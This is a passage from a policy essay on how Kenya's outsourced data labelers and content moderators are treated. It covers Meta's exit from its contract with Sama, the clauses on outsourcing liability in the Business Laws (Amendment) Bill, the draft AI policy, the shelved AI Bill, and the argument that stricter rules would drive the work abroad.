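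Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that, to establish jurisdiction in the hate speech case, the judge relied on the fact that Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Sama ran that center. Outsourcing the work therefore didn't keep Meta out of a Kenyan court, and may have helped to bring it there. Other AI companies could take this as a reason to treat Kenyan workers better or to send the work to another country.

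### Meta's break with Sama

In February 2026, Sama workers told Swedish newspapers that they had to label private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including scenes of people using the toilet and having sex. Meta ended the contract less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama tried to keep the work and failed. On 16 April, Sama told 1,108 employees that they would lose their jobs. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reported that they had six days' notice.

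Meta's motive for leaving Sama is disputed. WeeTracker suggests that the workers lost their jobs because they had spoken out, and the timing fits. The Slop News, a minor site, quotes Meta as saying that Sama didn't "meet our standards". Both could be true if Meta counted the leak as a failure to meet those standards. If Meta was enforcing rules meant to protect workers, those workers lost their jobs because the rules were broken.

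Whatever the reason, Meta's decision led to mass layoffs within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that working conditions are purely the employer's business. It also suggests a risk in Kinyua's method of naming and shaming, because a client may respond to bad publicity by leaving. Meta left after the publicity, and its 2023 withdrawal from moderation at Sama also followed a public dispute, though two cases don't prove that bad publicity caused either withdrawal.

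Rules for AI companies would therefore have to cover how they end contracts with vendors. Otherwise, dropping a vendor will often be the cheapest way to comply. For example, the rules could require a client to pay for a longer notice period and several months of counseling. The joint demands from 2024 already include care after a job ends, but they don't specify who should pay for it if the vendor has lost its main source of income.

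Sama's liquidation made that question practical. Perrigo reported that the company blamed the lawsuits. The lawsuits are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sama had lost one of its biggest clients seven months earlier, but employers may still cite the liquidation as proof that suing vendors destroys jobs. Even if the moderators win, they may have to compete with Sama's other creditors for whatever is left. Meta could still pay them if the court finds that it should.

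## What has Kenya's government done while promoting outsourcing jobs?

President William Ruto has promised a million jobs through IT-enabled services, which include call centers, content moderation and data labeling. The plan is appealing because Kenya has more graduates than graduate jobs. Kanyugi turned to outsourcing when his economics degree had not led to a career.

The Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 aims more broadly to make the country a regional leader in AI research and innovation. OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) lists its priorities as infrastructure, data, research, talent, governance, investment and ethics. Working conditions might fall under ethics, but they aren't a separate priority.

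In early July 2026, the Cabinet adopted an outsourcing policy and set up a standing committee on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). Later that month, the ICT ministry asked for comments on a draft AI policy that includes protections for data labelers. Those protections were apparently still only a draft in December.

Ruto has also sided openly with an outsourcing firm. At a town hall in Nairobi, he said that Sama had come to him for protection after workers sued it, and that it had planned to move to Uganda. He announced that the government had changed the law, so "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", according to Mutura (2025), *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. The law had not changed. The bill he seems to have meant was still before Parliament in July 2026, and its text doesn't provide the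 protection from lawsuits that he promised.

### What the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would do

Kenya had two Business Laws (Amendment) Bills in 2024, and the press sometimes confuses them. Ruto signed one that December, which dealt with banking, standards and special economic zones, according to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025). The one about outsourcing is Senate Bill No. 51, sponsored by Senate Majority Leader Aaron Cheruiyot.

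Most of the bill concerns foreign investment, housing and counterfeit goods. In the official text, Parliament of Kenya's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), three of the 24 clauses deal with outsourcing:

- **Clause 10** would extend the Employment Act's definition of an employee to people who do outsourced work or provide an "information technology enabled service", whether they work from home or at the firm's premises.
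- **Clause 11** would require employers in these industries to give workers the tools and equipment they need. It would also make the employer responsible for any claim about the employment contract, and the employer could not argue in its defense that another company had benefited from the work.
- **Clause 12** would put the same definition of an employee into the law on workplace safety and count remote locations as workplaces.

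Much of this would help labelers at outsourcing firms. Under clause 10, a freelancer, as Kanyugi was at CloudFactory, could argue that he was an employee because he worked in an outsourcing arrangement, without having to meet the tests Kenyan courts use now. Clause 11 could make the firm pay for a laptop and perhaps an internet connection, both costs included in the Living Tariff.

The bill's wording leaves a gap, though. It defines an employer as a person who has entered into a "contract of service", the legal term for an employment contract, and clause 11 applies only to employers. A company that signs labelers up as independent contractors could argue that it has no such contracts and so isn't an employer, even if the labelers fit the new definition of an employee. A platform like Remotasks could also argue that it isn't an outsourcing firm, and the bill doesn't define an "information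 technology enabled service". Judges might well reject these arguments, because otherwise the new definition would achieve very little, but a labeler would have to sue to get a ruling.

### Why workers oppose it

Kinyua wrote in mid-2025 that the DLA had joined a collective effort against the bill and was preparing for public hearings. She calls the bill a threat that would let outsourcing firms and platform owners exploit workers, but doesn't discuss its clauses. Kanyugi doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly. The detailed objections come from other groups.

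Thirty-five tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court in September 2025, with support from The Oversight Lab, which investigates how technology companies treat workers. They argued that the bill protects the foreign companies that control and profit from the work by making local outsourcing firms solely liable for workers' claims. COTU, Kenya's trade union federation, made much the same complaint in The Star's *Atwoli calls for Senate review of Business Laws Amendment Bill* (2025), and added that the bill would put undue liability on the local firms.

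The word "solely" is the petitioners' reading and does not appear in the text. Clause 11 doesn't stop a worker from also suing an AI company, but it would give the company a new argument. In the cases over Facebook moderation, Meta has already argued that its agent hired the moderators. If the bill passed, a client in Meta's position could add that Parliament had considered who should answer for outsourced workers and had chosen the vendor. The judge could reply that making one company responsible doesn't release another. I find that reply more convincing, but workers have spent years arguing over jurisdiction alone and have good reason not to want another preliminary dispute.

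Relying on the vendor is also risky for them because it may run out of money before they win, a real possibility now that Sama is in liquidation. The National Assembly could address this by adding a sentence to clause 11 that preserves claims against the company that commissioned the work.

Ruto promised Sama that nobody would be able to sue an outsourcing firm, but clause 11 of the bill would make such firms easier to sue. A commercial lawyer warned in TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* that rigid liability and the duty to supply tools could deter large outsourcing companies. If so, the bill could drive away the vendors that the government wants to attract, while the AI companies that hire them would carry less of the risk.

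Gig workers outside the labeling industry have a different complaint. In Kipruto (2026), *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, Wycliffe Alutalala, who has driven for Uber for 11 years and chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, says Uber doesn't pay health or pension contributions for him. He wants clause 10 to classify people hired online as employees. Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, calls the legislation "a good bill" but says it overlooks people attached to outsourcing firms. Her union had strongly opposed the bill earlier, so her position may have softened, or she may have been referring to the other clauses.

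### The government's answer and the bill's progress

Cheruiyot defends the bill by arguing that Kenya has to compete for outsourcing work and that its labor laws would still apply to employment disputes. In The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*, he says the trade ministry collected the bill's proposals from different industries. This partly supports the petitioners, who accuse technology companies of lobbying for the bill. They also point out that it appeared in November 2024, about two months after Meta lost its appeal over whether Kenyan courts could hear the moderators' cases. The timing and Ruto's remarks make a connection likely, but businesses often propose changes to business laws, and that alone doesn't make a proposal bad for workers.

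Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, presents clause 10 as a gain for workers because it would "fully recognise remote workers" as employees. In a speech reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he also told lawmakers that people in outsourcing don't necessarily need an appointment letter. That won't reassure labelers who are asking for proper contracts. Still, the bill would not change the existing rule that an employment contract of three months or more must be in writing.

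The bill reached its third and final reading in the Senate on 7 August 2025, according to *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*, a page on Mzalendo, a site that tracks Kenya's Parliament. The petitioners said that senators had ignored their written submissions. In June 2026 the High Court dismissed their case without deciding whether the bill was fair to workers. *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026) reports that Justice Bahati Mwamuye held that a bill is not yet law and that the National Assembly could still amend or reject it. Workers can return to court if the bill passes.

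On 8 July, the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, with debate due to resume on 28 July. There seem to be no reports of a final vote since then, so the DLA may still have time to ask for amendments.

### The draft AI policy

The draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy, 2026 is much closer to what the DLA wants. It names data annotators, content moderators and people who check the quality of AI systems, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers*. *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy, lists the aims as innovation, infrastructure, skills, development and economic resilience, with no mention of workers.

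The draft calls for guidelines on written employment contracts, psychosocial support, grievance procedures and minimum workplace standards. Employers would have a duty of care, requiring them to protect workers from prolonged exposure to disturbing material and give them access to mental health services. Any monitoring of workers would have to be proportionate. It covers both Kenyan companies and foreign ones that operate through outsourcing partners.

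The table sets these proposals and the Business Laws bill against the five demands.

| What Kanyugi and the DLA ask for | Draft AI policy | Business Laws bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employee status | Written employment contracts | Wider definition of an employee, but unclear for contractors and platforms |
| Pay that covers living and working costs | Comparison with international pay rates; employers disclose how they pay | Employer supplies tools; no rule on wages |
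| Psychological care | Duty of care and access to mental health services | Safety law extends to remote workplaces |
| Responsibility of AI companies for vendors | Covers foreign companies that commission the work | Vendor responsible; silent on the client |
| Kenyan rules for data work | Guidelines, with legislation to follow | Would become law if passed |

The match on pay is weaker than it looks. The draft's proposed "fair-pay reference framework" would compare Kenyan wages for labeling, moderation and quality checks with international rates. ITWeb Africa cites pay of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour for some Kenyan moderators and $21 to $27 for similar jobs in the United States, or roughly six to 18 times as much. Kenya would lose its price advantage if employers had to match American pay, but wages might not change at all if employers only had to report the gap. The Living Tariff, which is based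 on Kenyan costs, would be a better basis for a minimum, and the ministry could publish the international comparison alongside it.

The psychological care could also fall short of what workers want. A duty to prevent "prolonged" exposure may not help someone traumatized by a single video of child abuse. ITWeb Africa doesn't mention independent clinicians or care after a contract ends, both of which data workers jointly demanded in August 2024. If the duty falls on employers, a platform that denies being an employer could try to avoid it.

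A policy sets out what the government intends to do. It doesn't bind employers, so a labeler can't sue a company for ignoring it. Its obligations will become enforceable only when Parliament passes them into law or a minister puts them into regulations under an existing law. The draft would commit the government to preparing an AI governance act and includes a plan for reforming existing laws, as the lawyers Issaias and Khaoma explain in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*. The labor guidelines could come sooner, but companies might be free to ignore them, much like the DLA's code of conduct.

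The public had two weeks to comment on the draft AI policy, from 21 July to 4 August. CIPESA, which works on internet policy in Africa, urged the government to protect data annotators and content moderators, define who is liable when AI causes harm, and include the workforce in high-level policy discussions. The draft also promised a new act without acknowledging that the Senate already had a similar bill, according to Kambua's *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*. No submission by the DLA seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the association asked for changes. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the policy, *Kenya*, lists no stage after the consultation closed and the ministry began processing the comments.

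### The Artificial Intelligence Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored that similar bill, the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. It would have created an AI commissioner who could register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints. Companies that broke the rules could have been fined up to five million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of their turnover, and some offenses carried up to two years in prison.

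The Senate's ICT committee rejected the AI bill. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in October that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, so that the national policy could come first. This is a recommendation to the full Senate, but it leaves the bill with poor prospects.

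Labelers would lose fairly little directly if senators dropped the bill, because it was mainly about AI systems and the companies that use them and did much less for the people who produce the training data. *Kenya's AI Bill Must Put Workers at the Centre*, an opinion article published in The Standard in May, argued that the bill relied on a traditional idea of employment, gave unions no guaranteed seat on its advisory committee and did too little about surveillance at work. It called for senators to extend the bill's definition of a worker to people in AI supply chains, an amendment they could no longer make if they dropped the bill.

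Delay is probably the larger harm. CIPIT, a research center at Strathmore University, had noted that the bill arrived before Kenya had finished its national AI policy, and it is reasonable to want the policy settled first. But labelers now have to wait for the ministry to finish the policy and draft an act, and then for Parliament to pass it. The government could weaken or omit the labor provisions at any of these stages.

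The committee's worry about small firms is a reason to write labor rules carefully, but not to do without them. A Kenyan startup that adapts free software for farmers may not be able to afford lawyers or a large fine, while Scale AI and Meta can. Parliament could put the heaviest duties on companies above a certain size and still require every company to pay for finished work.

### Would stricter rules send the work away?

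The government made most of its choices out of the same fear, that clients will move the work to another country. They can do so without shipping any machinery because labeling is done over the internet. Ruto said that Sama had wanted to leave because Kenyans "were giving them trouble", and Kinyua also takes the risk seriously.

Ruto's story is weaker evidence than it appears, because a company that wants protection from lawsuits has good reason to tell the president that it might move to Uganda. Sama still employed more than 1,000 people in Nairobi in April 2026, although the law Ruto had promised was not yet in place. It may have stayed because it believed him. But weak rules evidently don't guarantee that jobs will stay. Those workers lost their jobs because Meta ended its contract with Sama, and Parliament had not passed any of the rules that supposedly drive companies away. Remotasks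 closed in Nigeria and Pakistan as well as in Kenya, which is hard to blame on Kenyan labor law.

The effect of stricter rules depends on how much they raise the client's costs. Suppose a new minimum had raised wages on OpenAI's contract with Sama from about $2 an hour to $3, and Sama had passed on the whole increase. OpenAI would have paid $13.50 an hour per worker instead of $12.50, or 8% more. Some clients would leave over that, but many probably wouldn't, because they would have to find and train a new workforce. If the minimum had been $16 an hour, which Anthropic says its subcontractors must pay, OpenAI would have paid $26.50, more than double. If only Kenya set a minimum that high, many people could lose their jobs. So the relocation argument is strong against a large pay increase but much weaker against a modest one.

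The effect of making clients liable is harder to assess. Liability would cost a client little when its vendor treats workers well, but possibly millions of dollars if hundreds of traumatized workers win in court. A cautious client could respond by paying for counseling and checking the vendor's payroll, or by avoiding Kenya. Clear duties would make the first response more likely, because the client would know what it had to do to stay out of court. The current uncertainty, with cases against Meta unresolved after more than four years, is probably unattractive to investors too.

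Kenya would have more bargaining power if its competitors had similar rules, which is one argument for the international convention on platform work that the DLA and its allies want. Conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labor standards, bind only the countries that ratify them. A convention would help Kenyan labelers only if Kenya ratified and enforced it, and it would do little to stop work from moving to countries such as India and the Philippines unless they ratified and enforced it too.
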